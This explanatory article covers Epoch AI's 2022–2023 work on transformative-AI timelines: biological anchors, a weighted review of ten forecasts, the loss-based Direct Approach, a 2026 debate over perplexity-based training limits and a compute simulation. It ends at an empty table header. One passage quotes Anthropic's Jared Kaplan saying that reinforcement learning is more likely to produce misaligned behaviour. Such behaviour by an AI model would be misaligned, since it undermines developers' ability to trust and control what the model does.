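# Epoch's research on transformative AI timelines, 2022–2023

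## Biological anchors and Epoch's review of timeline forecasts

Epoch AI, usually called Epoch, is a research institute that measures trends in artificial intelligence, including how much computing power developers use, what it costs, how much data they train on and how fast their algorithms improve. Jaime Sevilla and several colleagues founded it in 2022. In 2022 and 2023, it tried to use these measurements to estimate when transformative AI (TAI) would arrive. TAI means AI that, if widely deployed, would bring a change comparable to the industrial revolution. Forecasts of when it will arrive are called "AI timelines".

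Many of these forecasts treat computing power as the main constraint. A model's training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations, or FLOP, used to train it. Training adjusts a language model's parameters, the numbers inside the network, so that it predicts text better. The model processes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and its average prediction error is its loss. A scaling law is a fitted formula that predicts the loss from the number of parameters and training tokens. Forecasters can use it to work out how much data, and therefore how much compute, a model of a given size needs.

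### Cotra's biological anchors

In 2020, Ajeya Cotra, then a researcher at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, circulated a long draft report, *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors*. It separated the compute that a transformative model would need, given the algorithms of 2020, from the compute that a developer could afford in any later year. Nobody had trained such a model, so Cotra took the human brain as proof that general intelligence is possible and settled on six ways to count the computation behind it, called "biological anchors". The medians and weights below follow Epoch AI's 2022 summary, *Grokking Bioanchors*.

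| Anchor | What training TAI would take | Median FLOP | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lifetime | The computation of one brain from birth to age 32 | 10^28 | 5% |
| Brain-size network, short horizon | A network with the brain's processing power and quick feedback | 10^32 | 15% |
| Brain-size network, medium horizon | The same, with slower feedback | 3×10^34 | 30% |
| Brain-size network, long horizon | The same, with very slow feedback | 10^37 | 20% |
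| Genome | The brain's processing power, but only as many parameters as the genome has bytes | 10^33 | 10% |
| Evolution | All computation by nervous systems since the first neurons | 10^41 | 10% |

Cotra kept the remaining 10% for the possibility that all six figures are far too low.

The lifetime anchor is based on the computation a human brain performs over 32 years, or about 10^9 seconds. At roughly 10^15 FLOP per second, Cotra's central estimate, this comes to 10^24 FLOP. She thought this was much too low and raised it, because engineered devices tend to be less efficient than their natural counterparts and because a low requirement would have implied a substantial chance that a training run on the scale of AlphaStar, DeepMind's StarCraft-playing system, would already produce TAI.

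Cotra estimated the evolution anchor at about 10^41 FLOP by multiplying the 10^16 seconds since the first neurons by the 10^21 animals alive at any moment and 10^4 FLOP per second for each animal, about the level of a nematode worm. In *Revisiting the Evolution Anchor in the Biological Anchors Report* (2023), Ahuja and Schmidt re-examined this estimate during a mentorship programme of Epoch and the Forecasting Research Institute (FRI). They collected criticisms that would raise it to as much as 10^60 FLOP, then proposed an upper bound of about 2×10^40 FLOP, based on the solar energy reaching Earth and the rate at which a human body turns energy into computation. This bound is a fifth of Cotra's estimate, and the evolution anchor has only a tenth of the weight in her forecast, so the change has little effect on the final date.

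Most of the weight, 65%, lies on the brain-size networks. Cotra assumed that a transformative model would run at about 10^16 FLOP per "subjective second", the time in which it handles as much data as a person does in one second (three or four words, for a reader). That is ten times her figure for the brain, to allow for cruder design. From the ratio of computation to parameters in existing networks she derived about 3×10^14 parameters, slightly fewer than the brain has synapses. Training compute then follows from

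Training FLOP = F × H × K·P^α

where F is the computation per subjective second, H is the number of subjective seconds that one data point takes, and K·P^α is the number of data points that a model with P parameters needs, according to a scaling law. Take an H of 32 seconds, the middle of the short range on a logarithmic scale. One data point then costs about 3×10^17 FLOP, and a total of 10^32 corresponds to roughly 3×10^14 data points, or about one per parameter.

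H is the "effective horizon length", the amount of data the model must process before it's clear whether a small change to it helped or hurt. In predicting the next word, feedback comes almost at once. Cotra thought that short-horizon training could automate a good deal of paid work, such as answering customer-service calls. She also saw a case for much longer horizons, since a transformative model might need abilities that natural selection had shaped over generations lasting years. Her range was one subjective second to a billion, about 32 years. Because H multiplies everything else, it can shift the estimate by nine orders of magnitude, and Cotra called it her biggest source of uncertainty. The genome anchor also assumes long horizons, but far fewer parameters.

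In its January 2023 review of timeline forecasts, Epoch AI gave a full range of compute requirements from about 10^24 FLOP, the low end of the lifetime anchor, to 10^52 FLOP, the high end of the evolution anchor. Training Google's PaLM, a leading language model of 2022, took about 2.5×10^24 FLOP.

The supply of compute was easier to project, because Cotra could extend existing trends in three quantities:

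- Spending on the largest training run would double every two years after 2025, up to a ceiling of 1% of the GDP of the largest country.
- The price of computation would halve about every two and a half years, and level off after falling by six orders of magnitude.
- Algorithmic progress, the yearly fall in the compute needed to reach a fixed level of performance, would halve requirements every two to three years, up to a limit that differed between anchors.

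Together, these rates multiply effective compute (physical compute times the gain from better algorithms since a base year) by about two and a half each year, or tenfold every two and a half years, until growth reaches the ceilings. Cotra then calculated how much of her distribution of requirements was within reach each year. This gave an 8% chance of TAI by 2030, 47% by 2050 and 78% by 2100, with a median of 2052, which she rounded to 2050. She expected the method to overestimate the probability of TAI in the near term, where regulation or other unforeseen obstacles could intervene, and to underestimate it in the distant future, when researchers would probably have found routes to TAI other than enlarging the models of 2020. In *Draft report on AI timelines* (2020), the post sharing the report for comment, she described the individual estimates as "very much in flux".

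One of Cotra's supply estimates, the rate of algorithmic progress, was far too low. According to Astral Codex Ten's February 2026 retrospective, *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, her estimates of spending and computation per dollar were close, but algorithms improved by about 200% a year rather than the 30% she had assumed. Over ten years, 30% a year compounds to a 14-fold gain and 200% to a 59,000-fold gain. Cotra said in her report that she had spent less time on algorithmic progress than on any other main part of the model.

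Cotra had already moved her own forecast earlier in August 2022, to a median of 2040, with 15% by 2030 and 60% by 2050. She now thought that AI able to automate most machine-learning research would be enough to set off a transformation, a lower bar than she had used before, and deep learning had kept improving with scale. She has since turned to nearer milestones. In January 2026, on her blog Planned Obsolescence, she gave a 10% chance to near-full automation of AI research and development by the end of the year, and 5% to an AI that beats the world's leading expert in every domain. Within about two months she wrote on the same blog, in *I underestimated AI capabilities again* (2026), that her forecasts for software engineering already looked much too conservative. In August she scored a wider set of predictions there, in *Hurtling through 2026* (2026), and judged that milestones were arriving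 30% to 50% faster than she had expected. Neither the January nor the August post gives a new median for TAI.

### Ten forecasts and two averages

By late 2022, Cotra's report was one of many timeline forecasts, which disagreed by decades or more. To compare them, Epoch AI selected five forecasts based on an explicit model and five based on the judgment of a person or group. It left out influential work that gave no usable probabilities.

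Two of the models take the inside view, meaning they forecast from detailed trends in the inputs to AI. One is biological anchors. The other estimates when scientists could simulate a scanned human brain, based on whichever of the necessary hardware, money, scanning technology and neuroscience arrives last. Such a simulation would be transformative if it were cheap, but TAI could arrive without it.

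Outside-view models use broad base rates. Among these, Epoch's staff gave the highest rating to Tom Davidson's "semi-informative priors", which treats the history of AI research as a series of failed trials. It generalises Laplace's rule of succession, under which the chance of success on the next trial, after n failures, is 1/(n + 2). That rule implies a 50% chance of success on the first trial, which is absurd for AI. Davidson replaced this with a lower first-trial probability, p, and in the simplest version the chance after n failures becomes 1/(n + 1/p). If each calendar year from the field's founding in 1956 to 2020 counts as one failed trial, Laplace's rule gives about a 20% chance of success by 2036, while a p of 1/300 gives about 4%. The result also depends on the starting date and on how a trial is defined, since trials could be measured in researcher-years or growth in compute instead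 of calendar years.

Of the remaining two outside-view models, the insights-based model extrapolates from past discoveries at least as important as the LSTM (an influential neural-network design). It assumes that such discoveries keep coming at a steady rate and relies on a guess about what share of the necessary ones have already been made. The phase-transitions model extrapolates from economic history, building on the economist Robin Hanson's work on how many times the world economy doubled between past shifts to a much faster mode of growth.

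Five of the forecasts were based on judgment. AI Impacts had surveyed researchers who published at two leading conferences, and 738 out of 4,271 replied. Metaculus, a forecasting platform, pooled the forecasts of 314 users as of October 2022. Eight members of Samotsvety, a team of forecasters with strong records, also contributed. The other two were Cotra's personal forecast and one by Holden Karnofsky of Open Philanthropy.

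Eight Epoch staff members then weighted the forecasts in each group. They weighted models by how likely they judged the assumptions and method to be essentially right, and forecasters by how likely they judged that person or group to be well calibrated on this question. Epoch scaled each staff member's weights to sum to one, then averaged them across the eight.

| Forecast | TAI by 2050 | Median year | Weight |
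|---|---|---|---|
| Biological anchors | 47% | 2052 | 0.50 |
| Semi-informative priors | 11% | after 2100 | 0.28 |
| Phase transitions | 8% | after 2100 | 0.16 |
| Whole brain emulation | 25% | 2064 | 0.03 |
| Insights-based model | 8% | after 3000 | 0.03 |
| **Models combined** | **27%** | **2089** | |
| Samotsvety | 60% | 2043 | 0.40 |
| Metaculus | 63% | 2039 | 0.23 |
| Cotra, personal | 60% | 2040 | 0.17 |
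| Karnofsky | 44% | 2060 | 0.12 |
| AI Impacts survey | 40% | 2059 | 0.08 |
| **Judgments combined** | **57%** | **2045** | |

Most of the forecasts gave probabilities for only a few dates, such as 2050 and 2100. To combine them, Epoch needed a probability for every year, so it fitted a gamma distribution, a flexible curve often used for waiting times, to the known points of each forecast. The fit can distort a forecaster's view. Karnofsky, for example, had put the chance of TAI at more than 10% by 2036, about 50% by 2060 and about two thirds by 2100. Epoch fitted only the last two figures, and the resulting curve gives a 24% chance by 2030. Epoch warned readers about that extrapolation.

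Epoch combined the model curves with a weighted linear average. The models start from different assumptions, and each gives the probability of TAI by a given year if its own assumptions hold. Epoch used each model's weight to represent the chance that they do, so multiplying each probability by its weight and adding the results gives the overall probability. Judgment forecasters have already weighed many considerations, including some of the models, so Epoch treated their forecasts differently. It took the weighted geometric mean of the odds, which it considered good practice for pooling forecasts. To do this, it converted each probability p to odds, p/(1 − p), raised the odds to the power of the forecast's weight, multiplied the results, and converted the product back to a probability.

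An extreme forecast moves the geometric mean of odds more than the linear average. For two equally weighted forecasts of 50% and 1%, the linear average is 25.5%, because the 50% forecast alone contributes 25 points. The geometric mean of odds gives about 9%, because a 1% forecast counts as strong evidence against the event. Among Epoch's ten forecasts, the choice of rule matters mostly for the models. Pooling their 2050 figures by odds would give about 24%, compared with 29% by linear averaging. The judgment-based forecasts come to 57% under either rule.

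Multiplying each model's 2050 probability by its weight and adding the results gives about 29% (23.5 + 3.1 + 1.3 + 0.8 + 0.2). Epoch's table shows 27% because Epoch averaged the fitted curves, which do not pass exactly through the models' own figures. The printed weights also contain a smaller error. The eight individual entries average 0.52 for biological anchors, not 0.50, and 0.14 for phase transitions, not 0.16. Correcting this would add less than a percentage point.

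The disagreement among the staff matters far more than either discrepancy. Their weights ranged from 0.14 to 0.83 for biological anchors and from 0.08 to 0.50 for semi-informative priors. The combined models give about a 16% chance of TAI by 2050 using the weights of the person least convinced by biological anchors, and about 41% using those of the person most convinced. The combined median of 2089 therefore depends heavily on whose weights are used. It is so late because the outside-view models, which have nearly half the weight, give only a 15% to 21% chance of TAI by 2100, and it may not match any staff member's own forecast.

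Epoch AI presented the weights in its review as a rough guide to how much the team trusted each forecast relative to the others, not as the staff's full views on timelines. It also cautioned that the forecasts do not all predict the same event. Cotra's model concerns a change on the scale of the industrial revolution, whereas Samotsvety's forecasters were predicting a system that could pass an adversarial Turing test against a human in the top 5% who could consult experts.

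The forecasts are also not fully independent. Cotra's personal forecast is an adjusted run of the biological anchors model, and staff who favoured one tended to favour the other. Samotsvety's dates had moved earlier, which Epoch attributed largely to a shift from outside-view to inside-view models. The medians of the five judgment forecasts all fall between 2039 and 2060, but this close agreement is weaker evidence than it would be if the forecasts were independent.

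One reader raised a more basic objection to averaging in a comment on Cotra's *Draft report on AI timelines*. The commenter argued that her framework should not be averaged with rival views, because it can accommodate most of them. For example, someone who thinks the bottleneck is data rather than compute can raise the training requirement and replace the trend in algorithms with one for data gathering. The commenter wanted everyone to start from the framework and change its inputs. Unlike a weight of 0.50, this would at least show which input two forecasters disagree about.

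## The Direct Approach: estimating compute needs from prediction error

In February 2023, Epoch researchers Barnett and Besiroglu kept Cotra's framework but replaced its most important input, the estimate of how much compute TAI needs. *Scaling transformative autoregressive models* (Barnett and Besiroglu, 2023) based this estimate on the scaling laws of language models instead of on brains and evolution. An autoregressive model predicts each piece of a sequence from the pieces before it. Matthew Barnett named the method the "Direct Approach" in a post, *A proposed method for forecasting TAI* (2023). He thought it would most likely turn out to be useless for forecasting TAI, but that the existing models were probably worse.

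Barnett had several complaints about biological anchors. The six anchors spread the compute requirement over more than 20 orders of magnitude, which rules out very little. Cotra also used single values for the rates of algorithmic progress and of falling hardware prices, which made her dates look more certain than they were. Her model had many free variables and needed a lot of guesswork. Nobody could test it along the way, because it forecast no milestones before human-level AI.

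Cotra considered extrapolating the performance of AI systems directly, but dropped the idea because it was unclear how to measure performance. Barnett proposed using a language model's loss. In 2021 he extended the trend in loss until it reached estimates of "human-level" prediction, but he later found this too crude. If human level means the lowest loss that any model could reach, a scaling law implies that getting there takes infinite compute. It was more useful to ask how close to that minimum a model has to come.

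### From loss to detection time

Barnett and Besiroglu took their scaling law from Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind, who in 2022 trained more than 400 language models of various sizes on various amounts of text and fitted a formula to the losses:

L(N, D) = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

N is the number of parameters and D is the number of training tokens. The fitted constants were E = 1.69, A = 406, B = 411, α = 0.34 and β = 0.28. The terms A/N^α and B/D^β make up the reducible loss, which shrinks as the model and its training data grow. E is the loss that would remain with an infinitely large model and unlimited text.

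Training a model with N parameters on D tokens takes about 6ND FLOP, so a developer with a fixed compute budget can add parameters only by using fewer tokens. Training is "compute-optimal" when the split gives the lowest possible loss. Hoffmann and colleagues found that parameters and tokens should grow at about the same rate, and that the largest models of the time had been trained on too little text for their size. To demonstrate this, they trained Chinchilla, a 70-billion-parameter model that outperformed DeepMind's 280-billion-parameter Gopher with a similar amount of training compute. With compute-optimal training, the reducible loss is proportional to C^−0.154, where C is the training compute and the exponent comes from αβ/(α + β).

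The loss itself is a cross-entropy. At each point in a real text, the model gives some probability to the token that actually comes next, and the loss is the average of the negative logarithm of that probability. With natural logarithms the unit is the nat. Cross-entropy always splits into two parts:

cross-entropy = entropy of the text + KL divergence

The entropy is the unpredictability of the text itself, which no model can remove. The KL (Kullback–Leibler) divergence is the average of log(p/q), where p is the true probability of the next token and q is the model's. It is zero only if the model's probabilities are exactly right. Barnett and Besiroglu matched this equation to the scaling law by treating E as the entropy of human text and the reducible loss as the KL divergence.

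This is useful because the KL divergence determines how fast a judge can tell the model's text from human text. Imagine an ideal judge who knows both sets of probabilities and reads a text one token at a time:

1. The judge starts with even odds between human and model, so the logarithm of the odds is 0.
2. Each token adds log(p/q). If a human wrote the text, the average step equals the KL divergence.
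3. The judge stops on reaching a chosen confidence. For 90%, the odds must reach 9 to 1 one way or the other, which is a log-odds of plus or minus 2.2.

About one time in ten the judge stops at the wrong threshold. The average log-odds at the end, counted towards the right answer, are therefore 0.9 × 2.2 − 0.1 × 2.2, or about 1.76. An identity due to the statistician Abraham Wald equates this with the average number of tokens multiplied by the average step, so:

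tokens needed ≈ 1.76 / reducible loss

Halving the reducible loss doubles the length of text the judge needs. Strictly, if the model wrote the text, the average step is the KL divergence in the other direction, which training does not measure. The two divergences are nearly equal when the model's distribution is close to that of human text.

Human judges do not know these probabilities. Barnett and Besiroglu assumed that they draw the same conclusions as the ideal judge, only more slowly, and divided each step by a constant "slowdown factor". They showed that a judge who notices only a fixed fraction of the evidence would be just as slow on average. The length of text that a human expert needs is then

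k ≈ slowdown factor × 1.76 / reducible loss

They called k the model's "k-performance". To estimate the compute for TAI, a forecaster picks a k long enough that a model reaching it would be transformative, finds the reducible loss needed to reach that k, and uses the scaling law to convert the loss into compute. Barnett used the example of scientific research, which he simplified to writing high-quality papers. He suggested setting k to the length of a paper, between 3,000 and 10,000 words, because the most complex reasoning should appear over that length.

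The method assumes that a model is competent at a task if its output can't be distinguished from a human expert's. If the model were worse than experts at some part of the task, a skilled judge could identify it by looking for that weakness. Barnett and Besiroglu gave the example of a chess program with a k-performance of 250 moves against a grandmaster judge. Most games end well before move 250, so the judge usually could not tell the program from a grandmaster within one game, and it should play about as well as one.

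However, a model can do a task well without being indistinguishable from a human expert. For example, a program can play Go far better than any human in a style that no human would use. Training a model to imitate experts may therefore be much harder than training it to do their work, and Barnett and Besiroglu presented their result as an upper bound on the compute needed.

### A worked example

The figures below do not appear in Barnett and Besiroglu's paper. They come from applying its formulas to Hoffmann's constants at 90% confidence. (The paper omits an exponent from the formula for the compute-optimal split. Restoring it barely changes the loss.)

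Training Chinchilla took about 5.8×10^23 FLOP. At that budget, the compute-optimal reducible loss is about 0.24 nats, for a total loss of 1.93. An ideal judge would need about 7 tokens to identify the model's text.

For the slowdown factor, Barnett and Besiroglu asked Epoch's staff for estimates and averaged them into a distribution with its 15th percentile at about 10 and its 85th at 289. The median is about 53, and a judge 53 times slower than the ideal judge would need about 390 tokens, or about 300 words. Text ten times longer requires a reducible loss ten times lower, and so roughly three million times as much compute.

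| k-performance | Reducible loss (nats) | Training compute (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|
| 390 tokens | 0.24 | 5.8×10^23 |
| 5,600 tokens | 0.017 | 2×10^31 |
| 21,000 tokens | 0.0045 | 10^35 |

A paper of about 4,200 words has around 5,600 tokens, while the middle of the staff's estimates for the k that TAI would need is 21,000 tokens. The two results are not far from Cotra's medians for a brain-size network with a short horizon (10^32) and a medium horizon (3×10^34), although the calculation uses no facts about the brain. The smaller of the two runs would need about 4×10^16 tokens of text, so data could run short long before compute did.

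The results are very sensitive to both inputs, because compute rises with the 6.5th power of the ratio of k to the slowdown factor. Barnett's range of 3,000 to 10,000 words for the length of a paper gives requirements from 2×10^30 to 6×10^33 FLOP. Raising the slowdown factor from 53 to 289 lowers the requirement by nearly five orders of magnitude. The staff's 15th and 85th percentiles for k were 3,129 and 141,714 tokens. If k and the slowdown factor vary independently, the central 90% of the resulting distribution spans about 23 orders of magnitude. That is no narrower than the spread Barnett had criticised in biological anchors, at least before adjusting for the fact that the largest training runs so far had not produced TAI.

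Barnett and Besiroglu argued that their uncertainty, unlike Cotra's, would shrink with experiments. To measure the slowdown factor, they proposed having volunteers reveal a text word by word and stop when they were 90% sure whether a human or a model wrote it. Volunteers would be rewarded for speed and for being right about nine times in ten. Comparing their speed with the ideal judge's would give the factor, and repeating the test with different models would show whether it is constant. For k, they suggested applying the method to noughts and crosses, chess and Go, where the compute that programs needed to reach human level is already known. They had run neither test when they published.

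Barnett's own estimates were lower than the staff's inputs imply. In the 2023 post he gave 10^30 to 10^35 FLOP as his central range with 2022 algorithms and 10^40 as a reasonable hard upper bound. In a later discussion of *A compute based framework for thinking about the future*, he said that his distribution centred on about 10^32 FLOP with 2023 algorithms and had a standard deviation of three orders of magnitude. He had moved the original distribution down by a few orders of magnitude because it described an upper bound.

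### Objections and replies

Hoffmann and colleagues fitted their law to general internet text, of which research papers are a small part. One reader of Barnett's post objected that loss differs between kinds of text and that scaling laws probably do too. Another worried that developers could keep lowering the average loss by adding text unrelated to science, without improving scientific ability. Barnett agreed that a law fitted to scientific text would be better, but knew of no data for one. He said the post was more about the method than any conclusions, which is a fair defence of the method but leaves the estimates weak. If the exponent were 0.18 instead of 0.154 and Chinchilla's loss stayed the same, the compute requirement for 21,000 tokens would fall about 45-fold.

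The same reader doubted that E is the entropy of language, since it is the loss that one type of model would approach on one dataset. Barnett replied that the two should be equal for a sufficiently flexible type of model, but conceded that real models might never reach that entropy, for example because they can take in only a limited amount of text at once. The distinction matters a great deal at the losses in the table. If just 0.01 nats of E were error that the models never lose, a judge with a slowdown factor of 53 would catch the model within about 9,400 tokens on average, however much compute went into training. Hoffmann and colleagues gave E to two decimal places, and a 2024 refit of their data moved it by much more than 0.01. In *Review of Epoch’s Scaling transformative autoregressive models*, written for Epoch, Sempere (2023) raised the related concern that E can only be estimated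 together with the law's four other adjustable constants. He expected most of the uncertainty to come from whether scaling laws would continue to hold.

Research also involves more than writing. A reader pointed out that scientists spend heavily on equipment because they have to check their ideas against the world. Barnett's post had argued that a high-quality paper, free of fraud and statistical manipulation, must come from a process that includes the necessary experiments. In reply, he narrowed the claim, saying that the method was meant to predict when language models could reason reliably over long texts and that the further step to TAI was questionable.

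The narrower claim is easier to defend. A model could write a paper with invented measurements that are statistically indistinguishable from real ones, and no judge could detect this from the text alone. Barnett and Besiroglu allowed their judge tools and unlimited time, so the judge could rerun the experiment. But their formula includes only the evidence in the tokens, not evidence the judge gathers elsewhere.

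Some readers thought the method measured the wrong thing, because a significant new paper goes beyond everything in the training data. A model could match the style and content of past papers without being able to discover anything. Barnett answered that he wanted to measure how hard it is to train a model to think reliably over long sequences. He added that models already produced new work, such as GPT-3.5's poetry. Poems are weak evidence about scientific discovery, though they show that a model trained to predict text can do more than repeat it.

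Sempere connected this problem to an assumption in the mathematics. The tokens of a text depend on one another, so Barnett and Besiroglu could not use the simple version of Wald's test. They instead treated language as stationary and ergodic, which means roughly that its statistics stay the same over time and can all be estimated from one long enough text. Under that assumption, the average step per token settles to a constant. They acknowledged that real language does not behave this way but defended the assumption as a useful approximation. Sempere agreed that it was reasonable, but wondered whether it fails for texts that contain new discoveries.

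He was more critical of the slowdown factor. He argued that people who knew they were slow could correct for it and update faster, and that people also make mistakes, reading evidence for a human as evidence for a machine. The formula can account for such mistakes if they are random. A judge who misreads 40% of the evidence still moves towards the truth at a fifth of the ideal speed, which is a slowdown factor of five. But the formula cannot account for a consistent bias, such as trusting any fluent text, because more text would only make the judge more confident in the wrong answer.

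Sempere also asked about models that are nearly perfect except for a rare, obvious giveaway, like the malformed hands in some AI-generated pictures. A single giveaway would raise the judge's confidence far above 90%, but the derivation assumes the judge stops close to that threshold. He did not expect this to cause much error and recommended publication, but he wanted the authors to say more plainly that their result was a "conditional forecast" of an "upper bound".

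### The 2026 dispute over perplexity

In late 2026, AI developers began to argue about how well loss measures a model's ability. On 22 November, *Perplexity and Intelligence*, by OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki (2026), proposed perplexity as a common measure for comparing models from different developers. Perplexity is e raised to the power of the loss. Chinchilla's estimated loss of 1.93 nats corresponds to a perplexity of about 7, the same uncertainty as choosing among seven equally likely tokens.

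Pachocki also wanted developers to agree on limits, based partly on perplexity, that they would not cross until they could understand and monitor AI better. He expected "further transformative capabilities" at a log-perplexity of about 0.68 to 0.70, but did not know which ones (quoted in Davidmanheim, 2026, *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but*). OpenAI's leaders, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, backed the measure a week later. They called it the "closest approximation of model IQ" but did not say where the first limit should be (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*).

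Pachocki published the log-perplexity of 13 OpenAI models on a fixed sample of the company's own code. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026) found that log-perplexity fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, seven times as fast. The log-perplexities are not comparable with Hoffmann's 1.69, because code is more predictable than general text. To apply the Direct Approach to them, a forecaster would need to know how much of the loss on that code is irreducible.

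Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, replied on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026). He published Anthropic's own loss curve and called loss an excellent research tool, but saw three drawbacks in using it as a limit. The first is that pretraining loss does not reflect the gains from reinforcement learning, the later stage in which models practise tasks and receive feedback. According to 凤凰网's *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026), a Chinese news report on the reply, Kaplan compared OpenAI's GPT-4o and o1, which had almost the same loss but scored 127 and 142.5 on a broad measure of capability. GPT-4.5 had a lower loss than o3 but scored 12 points less. Kaplan also argued that a developer could make the loss look worse without weakening the model, and that a limit on pretraining would push companies towards reinforcement learning, which he considered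 more likely to produce misaligned behaviour.

Other critics found problems with using perplexity to compare models. Davidmanheim pointed out that Anthropic's models split text into more tokens per word than OpenAI's, which lowers their perplexity per token. *Perplexity Cannot Always Tell Right from Wrong* (2026) shows more generally that the model with the lowest perplexity is not always the most accurate, because perplexity also depends on how confident a model is.

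The Direct Approach would assign GPT-4o and o1, the models in Kaplan's comparison, almost the same k-performance. Reinforcement learning made o1 better at difficult problems without making its underlying model better at imitating human text. Barnett and Besiroglu had allowed for this gap between competence and indistinguishability. It supports their decision to call the result an upper bound and counts against reading that bound as an estimate of when TAI will arrive.

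The gap can also be large. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, noted that OpenAI's figures show little improvement in pretraining between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years apart, and concluded that nearly all of the company's progress in that time came from later stages of training. Ivanov, in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, found that among open-weight reasoning models with the same perplexity, capability still rose about half as fast as it did at the open-weight frontier (95% confidence interval 35% to 75%). Ivanov was unsure whether this result applies to the leading closed models. If it does, a compute requirement estimated from pretraining loss alone will be too high by a larger margin each year.

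## From compute needs to dates: the simulation and its results

To turn a compute requirement into a date, a forecaster also has to project how much compute developers will have. Cotra did this by extending three trends, which Epoch's researchers measured in detail during 2022 and early 2023. In May 2023, Epoch published an interactive simulation that combined these trends with the requirement from the Direct Approach.

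### The measured trends

*Compute Trends Across Three Eras of Machine Learning* (Sevilla, Heim et al., 2022) estimated the training compute of 123 milestone systems. Training compute doubled roughly every 20 months until about 2010, in line with Moore's law, and then about every six months from 2010 to 2022, or fourfold each year. From late 2015, a small group of very large corporate models were well above this trend, but their compute doubled only about every ten months. This slower rate is uncertain because the researchers chose the models in the group by intuition and justified the choice afterwards.

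Training compute can grow because hardware gets cheaper or because developers spend more. Epoch AI found that computing speed per dollar doubled every 2.46 years among 470 graphics processors (GPUs, the chips that train most AI models) released between 2006 and 2021, which supported Cotra's assumption of 2.5 years. Epoch AI's *Predicting GPU Performance*, by Hobbhahn and Besiroglu, models how long this improvement could last. The model assumes that transistors cannot shrink below about 0.7 nanometres, and predicts that GPUs of the current type will stop getting faster between 2027 and 2035, at 10^14 to 10^15 FLOP per second. It leaves out three-dimensional chips and other new designs.

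In Epoch AI's *Trends in the dollar training cost of machine learning systems* (2023), Ben Cottier estimated the training cost of 124 systems by dividing each system's training compute by the compute that a dollar bought at the time. Cottier found that the cost of a final training run rose by 0.49 orders of magnitude a year (90% confidence interval 0.37 to 0.56), or about threefold. For the large-scale models alone, the rate was 0.2 orders of magnitude a year, or about 1.6-fold. Extending the faster rate gives a training run costing 1% of US GDP in 2032, while Cottier's best guess, which used the slower rate, was 2040.

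Epoch differed most from Cotra on algorithmic progress. Her main source was a 2020 study by Hernandez and Brown, who found that the compute needed to match AlexNet, an image classifier from 2012, had halved every 16 months. She assumed slower progress for TAI because researchers can optimise directly for a narrow benchmark. Erdil and Besiroglu (2022), in *Algorithmic progress in computer vision*, showed that such estimates depend on the level of performance the researcher chooses. An old design with more compute can reach an easy target but may never reach a hard one, so better algorithms seem to matter little for easy targets and to explain almost everything for hard ones. In their test, the halving time fell from about eight months at 60% accuracy to less than one month at 88%.

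Erdil and Besiroglu avoided choosing a target by fitting a scaling law to over a hundred image classifiers, with the year of publication as an extra input. If one year improves performance as much as a given increase in compute would, that increase measures the year's algorithmic progress:

halving time in years = ln 2 × (effect of compute) / (effect of one year)

The central estimates for the two effects, 0.154 and 0.159, give about eight months. Resampling the data gave a mean of nine months, or 0.4 orders of magnitude a year, but the 95% confidence interval ran from under four months to more than two years.

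These measurements left Cotra's hardware trend in place, cut her halving time for algorithms from at least two years to nine months, and replaced her starting point for spending. Hadshar noted in *XPT forecasts on (some) biological anchors inputs* that Cotra had assumed a $1 billion training run in 2025, more than ten times the cost of the largest run Epoch had identified by 2023. The simulation therefore started from lower spending than Cotra's model but had effective compute grow faster. It also used ranges where she had used single values.

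### Adjusting the requirement

Epoch made two changes to the Direct Approach's distribution of compute requirements before using it. The first reduced the weight of low requirements, without ruling out everything below 10^25 FLOP, because training runs of about that size had not produced TAI. Epoch assumed that if TAI requires T FLOP, developers training at scale C succeed at a rate of (C/T)^0.3 per year, so those training at T FLOP would take about a year on average. It then multiplied the weight of each value of T by the probability that TAI would not have appeared during eight years of runs at about 10^17 FLOP, two years at 10^23 and one year at 10^25. A requirement of 10^22 FLOP loses nearly all its weight, while 10^25 keeps about a fifth and 10^32 keeps about 99%.

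The second change accounted for the method giving only an upper bound. Epoch multiplied each requirement's distance from 10^25, in orders of magnitude, by 5/7. A requirement of 10^35 is ten orders of magnitude above 10^25, and five sevenths of ten is about seven, so it becomes roughly 10^32. The fraction reflects Epoch's judgment that the bound is probably too high by no more than a few orders of magnitude. Epoch did not derive it from data, though it lowers a requirement of 10^35 by a factor of about 700.

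### One run of the simulation

Each run draws a requirement and a value for every other uncertain input, then calculates for each year:

effective FLOP = spending × FLOP per dollar × algorithmic gain

TAI counts as achievable in the first year this product exceeds the requirement. The probability of TAI by a given year is the share of runs in which that has happened by then.

Spending starts at $61 million, Epoch's estimate for the largest run of 2023, and grows towards a ceiling between 0.0137% and 1.46% of gross world product. The simulation calculates FLOP per dollar by multiplying a GPU's speed by its working life and dividing by a price of $5,000. The speed follows Hobbhahn and Besiroglu's projection, with further gains of up to 250-fold from specialising chips for AI. The algorithmic gain grows at the rate for computer vision multiplied by an adjustment factor, until it reaches a limit.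 The factor is the staff's estimate of how fast progress towards TAI is compared with progress in computer vision, and its median is about two thirds. The simulation does not model a shortage of training data.

The table illustrates a run with a requirement of 10^32 FLOP, using mid-range inputs from Epoch's page. Epoch did not publish the table. Each year, uncapped spending grows 2.9-fold, FLOP per dollar 1.6-fold and the algorithmic gain 1.8-fold. Spending is capped at 0.14% of gross world product, a limit of about $165 billion in 2023.

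| Year | Spending | FLOP per dollar | Algorithmic gain | Effective FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | $61 million | 4×10^17 | 1 | 2×10^25 |
| 2027 | $4.3 billion | 2.6×10^18 | 10 | 10^29 |
| 2030 | $82 billion | 1.1×10^19 | 61 | 5×10^31 |
| 2031 | $158 billion | 1.7×10^19 | 110 | 3×10^32 |

This run reaches TAI in 2031. If the requirement had been much higher, effective compute would have grown about threefold a year from then on instead of eightfold, because spending would have been close to its ceiling. Growth would have slowed further once GPUs stopped improving. This explains why the simulation's results include both very early dates and a long tail of late ones.

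### Three published medians

Epoch revised the simulation after its release, and its median moved earlier in the published results.

| Result | Median year | TAI by 2050 | TAI by 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
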